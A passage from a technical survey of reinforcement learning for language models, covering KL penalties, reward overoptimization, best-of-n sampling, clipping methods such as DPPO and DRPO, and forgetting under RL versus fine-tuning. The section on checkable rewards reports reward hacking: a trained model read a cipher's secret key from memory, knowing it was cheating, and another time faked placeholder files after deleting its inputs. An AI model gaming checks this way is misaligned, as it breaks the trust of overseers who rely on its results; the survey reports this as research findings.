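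They also noted that PPO's built-in step limit slows the growth of KL. The limit appeared to lead to less overoptimization than the explicit penalty did, and they did not know why.

### Later experiments

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) rebuilt this design with open models and wrong labels on a quarter of the training pairs. With a single proxy, only a penalty of 0.2 eliminated overoptimization, and it significantly lowered the final gold score. When the reward combined five proxies conservatively, for example by taking their lowest score, a penalty of 0.01 was enough and did not noticeably reduce performance. The penalty needed with a single proxy therefore also held back useful training, as stopping a run too soon does.

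*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* provides the clearest evidence that a penalty is not equivalent to early stopping. In its AlpacaFarm comparison, described in the previous section, every run already used early stopping based on the win rate during training. Adding a penalty still raised the share of preferred answers at all three model sizes, though it would have added little if it only imitated early stopping. Some of this gain may be due to tuning, since the researchers searched for the best penalty strength at each size and the unpenalised runs had no such setting to tune.

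On the summarisation task, models trained with reference resets also had higher gold scores at the same KL divergence from the initial model. The score therefore depended on how the model was trained as well as how far it had moved from the initial model.

The step limit may explain part of the disagreement with Gao and colleagues. Their PPO runs limited each step through clipping, even when the penalty was zero. The later experiments made only one update per batch of answers, so clipping had no effect, and removing the penalty removed more of what kept the model close to its starting model. Neither paper tested this explanation.

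### Best-of-n sampling

A developer can also use a reward model without training the policy. In best-of-n sampling, the reference model generates n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the highest-scoring one. The procedure behaves like a new policy, even though the model's weights stay the same.

Its distance from the reference model has a limit that depends only on n. An answer can win only if it appears among the n samples, and the chance of that is at most n times its original probability. No answer can therefore become more than n times as likely. The KL bound follows from ranking the answers by reward. If every answer is individually rare, one at quantile u of the ranking (u = 1 is the best) becomes n·u^(n−1) times as likely, and averaging the logarithm over the winners gives

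$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{best-of-}n} \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \le \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

For n = 16, the formula gives 1.84 nats. Many papers, including Gao and colleagues', treated it as exact. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula is an upper bound, and a loose one when a few answers are common. In the paper's example, two answers are equally likely. Best-of-n can at most double the probability of the better one, so the KL never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases.

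In the three-answer example, with C rewarded and A and B tied, the results are:

| n | A | B | C | Reverse KL | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.81 | 1.42 | 1.84 |
| 64 | 0.0007 | 0.0005 | 0.9988 | 2.29 | 3.17 |

Best-of-n uses only the ranking of the answers, so multiplying every reward by ten doesn't change which one it picks. With a KL penalty, it has the same effect as dividing β by ten. For rewards between 0 and 1, the penalty keeps every answer within a factor of exp(1/β) of its original probability. Matching the factor of 16 would require a β of 0.36, well above most of the values in the previous section.

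Moving further from the starting model also takes much more compute. Each additional nat requires about 2.7 times as many samples, so reaching the 20 nats that a penalty of 0.05 permits would take over a billion samples per prompt. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* stopped at 12,500 samples, about 8.4 nats. Generating and scoring that many answers for each of 1,000 prompts took roughly 700 GPU-hours.

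The cap matters for rare harmful answers, but it doesn't limit how far an answer's probability can fall. Suppose B is a refusal and the reward model ranks it last. The user then sees B only if all 16 samples are B, so its probability falls from 0.4 to 0.4^16, about 4 in 10 million. The reverse KL is still below 1.84 nats. The cap also applies only while the developer uses best-of-n sampling. A model trained on the winning answers can end up further from the reference model than the distribution of those answers is.

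A small KL does not rule out overoptimization either. Gao and colleagues also observed it with best-of-n, and found that reinforcement learning used far more KL for a similar change in reward. A KL of five nats therefore reflects more optimization with best-of-n than with PPO. The two methods looked much more alike when plotted against the proxy score instead of KL, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

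*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) describes a variant of best-of-n that picks one of the n samples with probability proportional to exp(r/β), instead of always taking the best one. The KL divergence from the penalised optimum to the resulting policy shrinks at least as fast as 1/n. In the three-answer example at β = 0.5, the paper's bound on this divergence is about 0.08 nats for 16 samples, so a developer can come close to the optimum without any training.

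### Stopping rules with a proof

Both early stopping and best-of-n sampling leave the developer to decide how far the outputs may move from the starting model's. Practical stopping rules mostly detect unstable training. *Efficient Hyperparameter Optimization for LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for instance, ends a trial if the KL grows too quickly for several consecutive steps, or if the training reward falls sharply or stays at zero. An overoptimizing run can pass both checks because its training reward is rising and its KL may grow steadily.

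Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, derived a rule that provably stops training before the true reward starts to fall. They represent a policy as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each situation. Expected reward is then a linear function of the point, so every reward has a direction in which it increases fastest. The true reward's direction is unknown, but they assume that it lies within some angle θ of the proxy reward's direction.

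Training first moves the policy almost straight in the direction of the proxy reward. Because probabilities cannot go below zero, the path eventually hits a boundary and has to turn along it. After each turn, the policy gains less proxy reward per unit of movement. Training stops when this gain falls below sin θ times its maximum, which is half the maximum if θ is 30 degrees. Every reward within an angle θ of the proxy is still rising until that point, after which at least one of them is falling.

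The researchers tested this on grids, random environments and decision trees, the largest with a few hundred states. Without the rule, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments. The rule prevented this every time, but stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the environment. The rule has to stop training as soon as any compatible reward would decrease, even if the true reward would have kept rising.

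If the angle is actually larger than θ, the guarantee no longer holds, and the result can be as bad as with no rule. For a learned reward model, a developer would have to establish θ, for example from expert judgements. The rule also requires the frequency of every action in every situation, and for a language model, every possible beginning of an answer is a situation. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating these frequencies from samples but warn that this may take a lot of computation and give noisy estimates.

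### When distance is the wrong measure

Early stopping, a limit on n and a KL penalty all keep answers close to the reference model's, whereas a reward model is reliable on answers close to its own training data. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how well these two sets of answers overlap. They trained the reward model both to score its training answers and to predict each next token in them. They counted an answer as unsupported if it contained any token that the reward model's predictions ruled out.

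The proxy agreed with a larger gold model on 75.91% of comparisons involving supported answers, but on only 58.10% of those involving unsupported answers, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The policy produced more unsupported answers as ordinary training went on.

BSPO assigns the lowest possible value to unsupported tokens and leaves the value of other tokens unchanged. This restricts the kind of answer the policy gives without penalizing distance from the reference model. In tests with a 7-billion-parameter policy and proxy reward models of three sizes, the gold score under BSPO kept rising past the KL distances at which runs with a KL penalty began to overoptimize. A limit on KL distance tight enough to exclude the unreliable answers also excluded many that the reward model could judge well.

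The gold standard was again a reward model, which is more consistent than human annotators. BSPO also assumes that the reward model is accurate on its own training data.

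## Reinforcement learning without a reference penalty

Many recipes for reasoning models and tool-using agents set β to zero, which removes the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Most still limit how far an update can move the policy, but they measure that distance from the policy that generated the latest answers.

### How clipping works

Training alternates between sampling and updating. The current policy, written μ in its role as sampler, generates a batch of answers. The trainer gives each answer an advantage Â, which is positive for better-than-average answers and negative for the rest. It then updates the weights, often several times on one batch. For each token it computes the ratio of the token's probability under the updated policy π to its probability under μ:

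$$q_t = \frac{\pi(y_t \mid s_t)}{\mu(y_t \mid s_t)}$$

Here s_t is the prompt plus everything written before the token. PPO maximises the sum over tokens of

$$\min\big(q_t\,\hat A,\ \mathrm{clip}(q_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A\big)$$

where ε is now the half-width of the permitted band, often 0.2.

At the first update every ratio is 1, so clipping has no effect. Suppose a token in an answer with a positive advantage starts with a probability of 0.10. Raising that probability improves the objective only up to 0.12. Above 0.12, the clipped term is the smaller of the two and doesn't depend on π, so the token's gradient is zero. If the answer has a negative advantage, the gradient is zero once the probability falls below 0.08. If the advantage is positive but the probability has fallen to 0.07, the unclipped term is the smaller one, so training can still raise the probability.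 The probability can move outside the range of 0.08 to 0.12, because one large update can overshoot it and updates to other tokens also change this token's probability.

The trainer then samples a new batch from the updated policy, which becomes the new μ. All the ratios return to 1, and the token's probability can rise from 0.12 to 0.144. The starting model does not appear in the formula, so these increases can accumulate. At this pace, the probability goes from 0.10 to 0.89 in 12 batches, and a token that starts at one in a million passes 0.5 after 72 batches.

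GRPO's original objective contains both this step limit and a KL penalty to the reference model. Carrino, Sassella and colleagues (2026), in *Are Complicated Loss Functions Necessary for Teaching LLMs to Reason?*, removed the ratio and the clipping but kept the penalty. They trained three models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters on 1,800 school mathematics problems. Without the ratio and clipping, average scores on five English mathematics tests were higher by a point or less. On two Chinese tests, the two Qwen models gained nearly 4 points and the Llama model lost 3.5. A step limit is therefore not always necessary, at least in short runs where the samples come from the current policy and a reference penalty is still in place. The recipes in this section instead keep the step limit and drop the reference penalty.

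### How small steps add up

A policy can still move far from its starting model when each step is limited to a small KL divergence. For example, if the policy is a Gaussian with variance 1, its KL divergence from another such Gaussian is half the squared distance between their means, so moving the mean by 0.01 gives a divergence of 0.00005 nats. After 1,000 of these steps in one direction, the mean has moved by 10 and the policy is 50 nats from its start, though the divergences of the individual steps add up to only 0.05 nats.

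If each step instead goes left or right at random, most of the movement cancels. The expected squared distance then grows in proportion to the number of steps, and the expected KL after 1,000 steps is 0.05 nats. The last column below shows a mixture, in which a tenth of each step's length (0.001) always points the same way and the rest is random:

| Steps of 0.01 | All in one direction | Random | One tenth steady |
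|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 nats | 0.005 nats | 0.01 nats |
| 1,000 | 50 nats | 0.05 nats | 0.55 nats |
| 10,000 | 5,000 nats | 0.5 nats | 50 nats |

All three policies have the same step limit. In a long training run, even a slight steady push dominates, because its contribution grows with the square of the number of steps.

In real training, sampling noise pushes the policy in varying directions, while a reward that keeps favouring the same behaviour pushes it steadily until there is little reward left to gain. Lambert shows the logs of a GRPO run on OLMo-2-7B, an open base model, with β set to zero. Over about a million episodes, the reward climbed, while the KL from the starting model rose and then fluctuated. It stopped growing steadily even without a penalty, but no setting in the run determined the distance at which this happened. Sampling from the model itself also favours solutions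 near the starting model, as the next section explains.

### Recipes that set β to zero

*Recent reasoning research*, a review in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, describes two open recipes from 2025 that helped establish training without a KL penalty. DAPO, a modified form of GRPO, drops the penalty to help learning. Open-Reasoner-Zero trains a base model with PPO, and its developers reported the best stability and final performance with no KL term in either the loss or the reward.

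The review gives two reasons for dropping the penalty. First, a base model has to change a great deal to become a reasoning model, for example by writing much longer answers, and a penalty limits that change. Second, there is no learned reward model to overoptimize. The review accepts the argument for base models but adds that a penalty could still help when training starts from an instruction-tuned model.

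Later recipes for models that use tools dropped the penalty. According to Lambert, the developers of the open-weight model GLM-5 removed it "to accelerate RL improvement", and Moonshot AI's recipes from Kimi K2 to Kimi K3 have neither a KL penalty nor a reference policy. Thinking Machines sets the penalty coefficient in its training tool to 0.0 by default and lists a range of 0.01 to 0.1 for users who want a penalty. Lambert reports that the open-instruct library defaults to 0.05.

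*Tmax* (Ivison, Yin and colleagues, 2026) built on open-instruct but set β to zero. It trained models to complete tasks at a computer's command line, using 14,600 synthetic tasks with automatic checks. A 9-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 model improved from 16.1% to 28.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of such tasks. The model also improved on tests outside the training set, from 44.0% to 53.5% on repairing real software and from 73.3% to 91.1% on competition mathematics. Training without a penalty did not weaken the model's other abilities, at least as measured by these tests.

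The runs were unstable, however, and often collapsed after 300 steps. A small KL penalty made the collapses less severe but lowered the overall reward. This is direct but limited evidence of a trade-off, since Ivison and colleagues describe it in one sentence, without figures. Lambert, who cites the result as a reason for the wider change, is a co-author of the paper.

### The case for keeping a small penalty

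NVIDIA's researchers argue in *Scaling Up RL* that the case for removing the penalty applies mostly to base models that have had no supervised fine-tuning. They started from a distilled model that already wrote coherent chains of reasoning, and found that a penalty made training more stable.

Their main concern was entropy collapse, in which the model concentrates nearly all its probability on a few answers early in training. This gives GRPO little training signal, because the answers in a group are all alike. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes the samples more varied, only delayed the collapse. DAPO's changes to clipping and sampling slowed it, and the KL penalty worked better.

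It is surprising that β = 0.0001 could do this, since it lets the policy move so far from the reference model. The form of the penalty may explain it. GRPO scales advantages to a size of around 1. With k3 in the loss, the penalty opposes a token that has become more likely than under the reference model with a weight of at most 0.0001, which is negligible. A token that has become 10,000 times less likely gets a weight of about 1 in its favour, as strong as a typical reward signal. The penalty would therefore do almost nothing to stop new behaviour, but it could keep the policy from abandoning old behaviour completely, provided the trainer still sampled that behaviour occasionally.

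The command-line experiments only partly support NVIDIA's distinction between starting points. Qwen 3.5 had already been through extensive post-training, and a penalty reduced the collapses, as expected from NVIDIA's argument. But the penalty also lowered the reward, and Ivison and colleagues preferred to stabilize training with larger groups of samples and a different step limit.

### Why long tool-using runs need a different limit

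In large training systems, the program that generates answers and the one that updates the weights use different numerical code, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token even with identical weights. Stale samples, which come from an earlier version of the weights, widen this gap between the sampling policy and the trained policy. The model therefore trains on text that it would generate with a slightly different frequency.

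The problem grows with the length of the task. An agent may take more than 20 turns, reading a command's output after each, and a small early difference affects every later turn. Ivison and colleagues saw no instability in pilot runs with fewer than five turns, but instability increased after ten. Researchers at Microsoft (2026) describe a related failure, in which tool outputs lead the model into situations that are improbable under the reference policy, where the variance of training grows. This can go undetected if KL is only averaged over the whole run.

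Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* that PPO's clipping is a poor safeguard here. They measure how much probability has moved between two policies by total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their token probabilities. Clipping instead uses q_t, the sampled token's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under μ, the policy that generated it. The average of |q_t − 1| over samples from μ is twice the total variation, so clipping in effect relies on an estimate from a single token. That estimate is often badly wrong when the vocabulary has many rare tokens.

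Their remedy, DPPO, replaces the ratio test. It blocks a token's update only if the update would move the token's probability further from μ and the measured divergence already exceeds a threshold δ. Computing the full divergence takes too much memory, so the simplest version uses the change in the sampled token's own probability, |π − μ|. Two of Qi and colleagues' examples show the difference, here with ε = 0.2 for PPO and δ = 0.1 for DPPO:

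| Change in the token's probability | Ratio | PPO | Probability moved | DPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 to 0.01, rewarded | 100 | Blocks | 0.0099 | Allows |
| 0.99 to 0.80, penalised | 0.81 | Allows | 0.19 | Blocks |

### What the DPPO experiments found

Qi and colleagues tested stability on 1,460 mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model could already solve some of the time, so a stable method should approach 100% accuracy. Methods with no step limit drifted away from the sampling policy and collapsed, even at the very low learning rates common in this training. DPPO came close to 100%.

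The limit has to be measured from the probabilities that produced the text, and this choice mattered as much as having a limit. Many open implementations instead recompute the old policy's probabilities with the training program and limit the distance from those. When Qi and colleagues made only that change to DPPO, it collapsed too.

They then looked for the smallest change that would make a method with no limit on its updates work. It was enough to block updates that reduced a token's probability by 0.5 or more in an answer with a negative advantage. These were at most 0.5% of all updates. They suggest this probably worked because harshly penalising a token to which the model assigns high probability damages its existing knowledge.

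In larger runs on about 13,000 mathematics problems, with models of 8 and 30 billion parameters, DPPO learned faster than GRPO and avoided the collapses that were common with the other methods. Ivison and colleagues used DPPO for their agents and found that it seemed to limit collapse but did not prevent it. Carrino and colleagues' good results without clipping are consistent with these findings because their runs were short, with answers of at most 512 tokens.

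The theory behind these limits gives no guarantee at the thresholds that trainers use. For rewards of at most 1 and answers of T tokens, Qi and colleagues prove that an update's true improvement is at least its estimated improvement minus

$$2\,T(T-1)\,D_{\max}^2$$

where D_max is the largest total variation at any token position. For T = 1,000 and D_max = 0.1, this error term is about 20,000, while the reward can change by no more than 2 even if it may be negative. To bring the term down to 0.1, D_max would have to be about 0.0002. The case for DPPO therefore rests on the experiments.

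DPPO can also let a policy leave its starting model faster than PPO does. Limiting |π − μ| to δ keeps each token's ratio within δ/μ of 1, so the rarest tokens have the widest range. Under PPO, the token that started at a probability of one in a million needed 72 batches to pass 0.5. With δ = 0.1, it can gain 0.1 per batch and pass 0.5 after five. A reverse KL penalty would penalize this kind of change most heavily.

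### Smoother limits

DPPO switches a token's gradient off abruptly at the threshold and provides no force to bring the token back. DRPO, from Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL*, multiplies the gradient by a weight that changes gradually:

$$w_t = 1 \mp \frac{|\pi(y_t \mid s_t) - \mu(y_t \mid s_t)|}{\delta}$$

The sign is minus for an update that moves the token's probability away from μ and plus for one that moves it back. For δ = 0.1, the weights are:

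| Probability moved so far | DPPO, moving away | DRPO, moving away | DRPO, moving back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.10 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.20 | 0 | −1 | 3 |

A negative weight reverses the update and pulls the token back towards the boundary. Yao and colleagues report more stable and efficient training across several model sizes and numerical precisions. Ordinary KL penalties towards the sampling policy sometimes did worse in their tests, because their gradient depends on the probability ratio and so has the same weakness as PPO's clipping.

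DRPO's correction pulls the model towards the latest sampling policy. For each token, the objective is highest when the probability has moved by exactly δ in the direction the reward favours. In the next batch, the change is measured from the updated policy. Like clipping, the correction regulates how fast the model changes but doesn't limit its total distance from the starting model.

Lambert reports that GLM-5 and Kimi also discard the gradients of tokens whose probabilities have moved too far from those under the sampling policy. DPPO uses a single token's probability ratio to judge whether an update leads away from the sampling policy. *Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL* (2026) refines this test by using the divergence between the full distributions instead.

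### Do checkable rewards need less anchoring?

Lambert argues that the KL penalty's role is shrinking because verifiable rewards are much less prone to overoptimization than reward models. This is plausible because a program that checks only the final answer is just as accurate when the reasoning before it looks strange. Moving away from the reference model therefore does not make the reward less reliable, which removes one of the main reasons for the penalty.

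The argument depends on the checker testing what the developer wants, and checkers for agent tasks often don't. Ivison and colleagues later had another language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, review their tasks. It classified 76.4% as having checks so weak that a model could pass without finishing the job, and another 10.9% as making the answer or the tests visible to the model. It found no problem in 7.7%. The team repaired or removed the faulty tasks.

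Ivison and colleagues also found two clear cases of cheating by the trained 9-billion-parameter model on Terminal-Bench. In one, the task was to break a cipher, and the model read the secret key from the program's memory. It described this as cheating in its reasoning but submitted the answer anyway. In the other, it accidentally deleted the documents it was meant to process, then created placeholder files and wrote the expected results by hand. Both attempts scored zero. They do not settle how the behaviour relates to their training recipe.

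Restoring the penalty would not necessarily prevent this kind of cheating. Suppose the starting model finds a certain trick once in a million attempts, and the trick gets a reward of 1 while every other answer gets 0. The optimal policy uses the trick about 2% of the time at β = 0.1, 99.8% of the time at β = 0.05, and practically always at NVIDIA's 0.0001. Setting β to zero therefore gives up little protection against exploits compared with using a very small β, while better checks help at any β.

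Even a correct checker rewards only what it measures, so other behavior can get worse. In one stage of NVIDIA's long run, the model began to repeat its answers and fail to stop, despite a small reference penalty. The researchers then changed the reward to include a deduction for such endings. This works for faults that someone notices and can write a rule for. *CARE-RFT* reports losses in factual accuracy and calibration without a penalty. These are harder to catch this way, because a checker that sees only the final answer gives the same score to a well-calibrated model and an overconfident one.

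## Training on the model's own samples

Reinforcement learning tends to leave a model closer to its start than supervised fine-tuning does, even when the objective has no penalty for moving away. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) argues that this is because training on the model's own samples leads it to a solution close to where it began, out of all those that solve the task. The paper also argues that this closeness preserves the model's other abilities. The two claims are separate, because a model could stay close on the training prompts and still lose abilities elsewhere, or move a long way and lose none.

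### The closest policy that solves the task

Suppose a program marks each answer right or wrong. In rejection sampling, the trainer draws answers from the model and discards the wrong ones. The answers that remain follow the model's original distribution p, restricted to the set S of correct answers. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, of all distributions that are always correct, this one has the smallest reverse KL from the original. For any distribution q that gives only correct answers,

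$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid S)\big) - \ln p(S)$$

where p(S) is the original model's chance of being right. The last term does not depend on q, and the term before it is zero only when q is the restricted distribution.

If B and C are both correct in the three-answer example, the reference model is right half the time. Dropping A and rescaling gives B a probability of 0.8 and C 0.2, with a reverse KL of ln 2, or 0.69 nats. SFT on a dataset containing only C reaches the same accuracy with a reverse KL of 2.30 nats.

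| | A | B | C | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct answers, rescaled | 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.69 | Infinite |
| SFT on C alone | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.30 | Infinite |
| Closest policy with 99% accuracy | 0.01 | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Ordinary gradient, at 99% accuracy | 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.76 | 1.72 |
| SFT on C, at 99% accuracy | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 2.16 | 3.20 |

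The penalised optimum also approaches the rescaled distribution as β falls to zero, because the optimum never changes the odds between equally rewarded answers.

Even the closest model that always succeeds can be far from the starting model. Its KL divergence from the starting model is −ln p(S), where p(S) is the starting model's probability of success. That distance is 0.69 nats if the starting model succeeds half the time, 4.6 nats if it succeeds 1% of the time, and 13.8 nats if it succeeds one time in a million.

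To extend the result from rejection sampling to reinforcement learning, Shenfeld and colleagues treat each update as two moves. The trainer restricts the current policy to its correct answers, then fits the model to the result. Their theorem is that repeating this leads to the always-correct policy with the smallest reverse KL from the start, among those the model can represent. It assumes that:

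- there are finitely many answers and the reward is 0 or 1;
- the policies form an exponential family (a class of distributions that includes softmax tables) and give every answer some probability;
- the family contains an always-correct policy;
- each fit is exact, or the fitting errors add up to a finite total.

A policy that gives every answer a nonzero probability will sometimes be wrong unless every answer is correct, so the theorem can only describe a limit that training approaches. Shenfeld and colleagues also point out that neural networks do not generally form an exponential family.

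The assumption of exact fits matters too. A real update is one small step along the ordinary gradient, which favours answers that are already likely, so B becomes increasingly likely relative to C. When the policy is a table of probabilities, B is at 0.96 and C at 0.03 by the time accuracy reaches 99%. The policy's reverse KL is then 0.76 nats, still close to the minimum of 0.64 for that accuracy, but it has almost stopped giving C, even though C is also correct.

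### Does on-policy data keep models close?

Elcock and colleagues used a KL penalty in their RLVR runs, so they cannot separate its effect from that of on-policy data. Shenfeld and colleagues ran reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and trained a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model to pick up a can in simulation. The reward was 1 for success and 0 otherwise. For SFT, they used correct solutions from DeepSeek R1 for mathematics and correct answers from GPT-4o for chemistry.

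How much a method forgets depends on its training settings, so the researchers trained dozens of language models and compared the best trade-offs each method could reach between learning a new skill and keeping existing abilities. They measured what the models had lost with six tests unrelated to the new skill, including general knowledge, instruction-following and coding. Scores on these tests barely changed as reinforcement learning improved the new skill, but they fell under SFT, most sharply when the new skill was mathematics, where even a small gain came with a large drop. SFT on the chemistry questions showed the same trade-off in models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

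Reinforcement learning differs from SFT in two ways that could explain this: it uses the model's own samples, and it pushes wrong answers down. Shenfeld and colleagues separated the two by comparing four methods on the chemistry task:

| | Learns from correct answers only | Also pushes wrong answers down |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own samples | 1–0 Reinforce | GRPO |
| Fixed text from other models | SFT | SimPO |

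1–0 Reinforce amounts to SFT on the model's own correct answers, with new samples at every step. SimPO raises the probability of a correct answer relative to a wrong one and uses no reference model. The two on-policy methods, GRPO and 1–0 Reinforce, reached the same accuracy as SFT and SimPO with less forgetting and a much smaller KL divergence from the starting model. Learning from wrong answers doesn't explain this difference, because 1–0 Reinforce trains only on correct ones.

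Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, reached the same conclusion with four Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on instruction-following, general knowledge or Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. They then measured the average loss on the tasks they had not trained, including competition mathematics and two safety tests. For the larger models, the gain on the trained task and the loss on the others were, in percentage points:

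| Gain / loss | Llama 8B, SFT | Llama 8B, GRPO | Qwen 7B, SFT | Qwen 7B, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-following | 25.2 / 27.8 | 18.4 / 3.4 | 24.2 / 5.6 | 17.0 / 0.2 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 / 38.5 | 14.6 / −0.2 | 9.4 / 14.6 | 8.4 / 0.2 |
| Countdown | 25.5 / 36.4 | 60.4 / −0.5 | 10.4 / 29.2 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

A negative loss is an improvement. In one extreme case, SFT on Countdown cut the Llama model's win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark, from 41.6% to zero. After GRPO, the win rate was 42.0%.

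These GRPO runs used a KL penalty with β = 0.05. When Chen and colleagues removed it, the balance of gain and loss stayed about the same, except when they trained the Llama models on instruction-following. They also replaced GRPO with REINFORCE, an older algorithm that does not compare each reward with a group average. The models trained with REINFORCE learned less, but in most cases forgot about as little.

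How recent the samples are also matters. In Chen and colleagues' Self-SFT method, they drew five answers per prompt from the starting model, kept the correct ones and ran two epochs of SFT on them. According to the lemma, these answers come from the closest policy that solves the task. Models trained this way still forgot a great deal. The 1-billion-parameter Llama model lost 34.6 points on other tasks after training on general knowledge, and its forward KL from the starting model was 39.3, compared with 4.1 under GRPO. This is probably because repeated training on a handful of answers teaches the model those answers rather than the distribution they came from. The learning rate may also have been too high, which a later section discusses.

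When Chen and colleagues drew new answers from the model at the start of each epoch, SFT matched or beat the accuracy of ordinary SFT with little or no forgetting. Once every sampled answer is correct, the expected update in 1–0 Reinforce is zero, because the model already matches its own samples. Training on a fixed dataset, by contrast, keeps changing the model until it reproduces the data. SFT on answers saved from a GRPO run caused only slightly more forgetting than GRPO itself, so the samples do not have to come from the exact model in training to limit forgetting.

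### Does distance predict forgetting?

Shenfeld and colleagues looked for a quantity that would predict forgetting under any training method. Training language models thousands of times would take too much compute, so they built a toy task from pictures of handwritten digits. A small network had to name any digit with the same parity as the one pictured, so for a 3, the answers 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 were all correct. They first trained the network on this task and on recognising clothing, then on digits alone, and measured how much clothing accuracy it lost. One SFT dataset labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1, while another used labels picked at random from two permitted ones.

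Forgetting followed a single curve when plotted against the forward KL on the digit pictures, regardless of the method or labels used to train the network. A quadratic fit had an R² of 0.96. The R² was 0.93 for reverse KL, 0.80 for total variation, and 0.34 to 0.58 for measures of how far the weights or internal activations had moved. In the language models, the fit with forward KL was weaker, with an R² of 0.71.

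Distance and forgetting both grow as training continues, and the data included checkpoints from the middle of runs, so a good fit does not show that distance causes forgetting. A test with "oracle" labels is better evidence. For each picture, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the distribution over correct labels that was closest to the starting network's, and drew the SFT labels from it. The network trained on these labels kept more of its clothing accuracy than the ones trained by reinforcement learning. In the toy task, at least, off-policy data can preserve earlier accuracy better than on-policy data if its target distribution is close enough to the starting network's.

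The oracle minimises forward KL, which, as the table above shows, is infinite for any policy that assigns zero probability to an answer the starting model could give. Among policies that are always correct, though, minimising the finite part of forward KL gives the same rescaled distribution as minimising reverse KL. With ten possible labels, a trainer can calculate this distribution exactly and the network can learn it. For a language model, the nearest practical equivalent is Self-SFT, which caused heavy forgetting.

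Chen and colleagues tested the prediction on their own models, estimating forward KL from 100 examples. Across all models, methods and tasks, its correlation with forgetting was 0.52, so a straight line would explain only about 27% of the variance. The figures for the two smaller models show where the prediction works and where it fails:

| Loss in points / forward KL | Self-SFT | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
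| Llama 1B, instruction-following | 6.9 / 52.4 | 26.2 / 61.1 | 1.6 / 2.6 |
| Llama 1B, general knowledge | 34.6 / 39.3 | 28.9 / 48.4 | 0.3 / 4.1 |
| Llama 1B, Countdown | 25.3 / 796.7 | 24.2 / 1,254.7 | −0.6 / 70.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, instruction-following | 3.0 / 25.0 | 6.2 / 47.8 | 0.6 / 1.5 |
| Qwen 1.5B, general knowledge | 14.0 / 3.0 | 11.9 / 9.2 | 0.5 / 0.4 |
| Qwen 1.5B, Countdown | 19.5 / 896.1 | 29.5 / 846.6 | 0.9 / 34.9 |

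GRPO had the smallest KL and the least forgetting in every case. Between the two kinds of SFT, however, the model with the higher KL forgot less in four of the six comparisons. KL values are also not comparable across tasks, so a developer could not use one KL threshold for all of them. The Qwen model lost less than a point at a KL of 34.9 on Countdown, but 14 points at a KL of only 3.0 on general knowledge.

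### When on-policy training still forgets

In a simulation with simple bell-shaped distributions, Chen and colleagues found that reinforcement learning also began to forget as they moved the new target further from anything the model already produced. This agrees with the formula −ln p(S), by which a model must move further from its starting point when successes are rarer.

New facts are an extreme case, because a model is unlikely to produce them by sampling. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal, 2026) reports results from training four instruction-tuned models on invented news articles and biomedical documents, with no checker to supply a reward. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered one 7-billion-parameter model's scores by nearly 15 points in instruction-following and over 25 in mathematics. On-policy fine-tuning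 and adding a KL penalty each did about as much damage. The paper's method, a form of self-distillation covered in a later section, kept both drops under 5 points.

The losses were concentrated in skills the models had acquired in post-training. The more a skill had improved from the pretrained to the post-trained model, the more fine-tuning reduced it, with a correlation of about 0.9. Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning pulls a model back towards its pretrained behaviour. A model's overall distance from its starting model would not show this, because it doesn't distinguish between kinds of change.

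The most direct challenge comes from Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*. They suspected that earlier studies had used tasks too familiar to the models, so they chose five recent ones that combine images and text: medical questions, navigation, geometry, puzzles and financial charts. They trained Qwen3-VL models on these one after another. The table shows how many points of accuracy the models lost, on average, between the end of training on each task and the end of the whole sequence:

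| | 2B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 22.2 | 22.5 | 20.0 |
| GSPO, a variant of GRPO | 14.8 | 14.1 | 13.8 |
| GRPO without a KL penalty | 11.6 | 10.9 | 9.5 |
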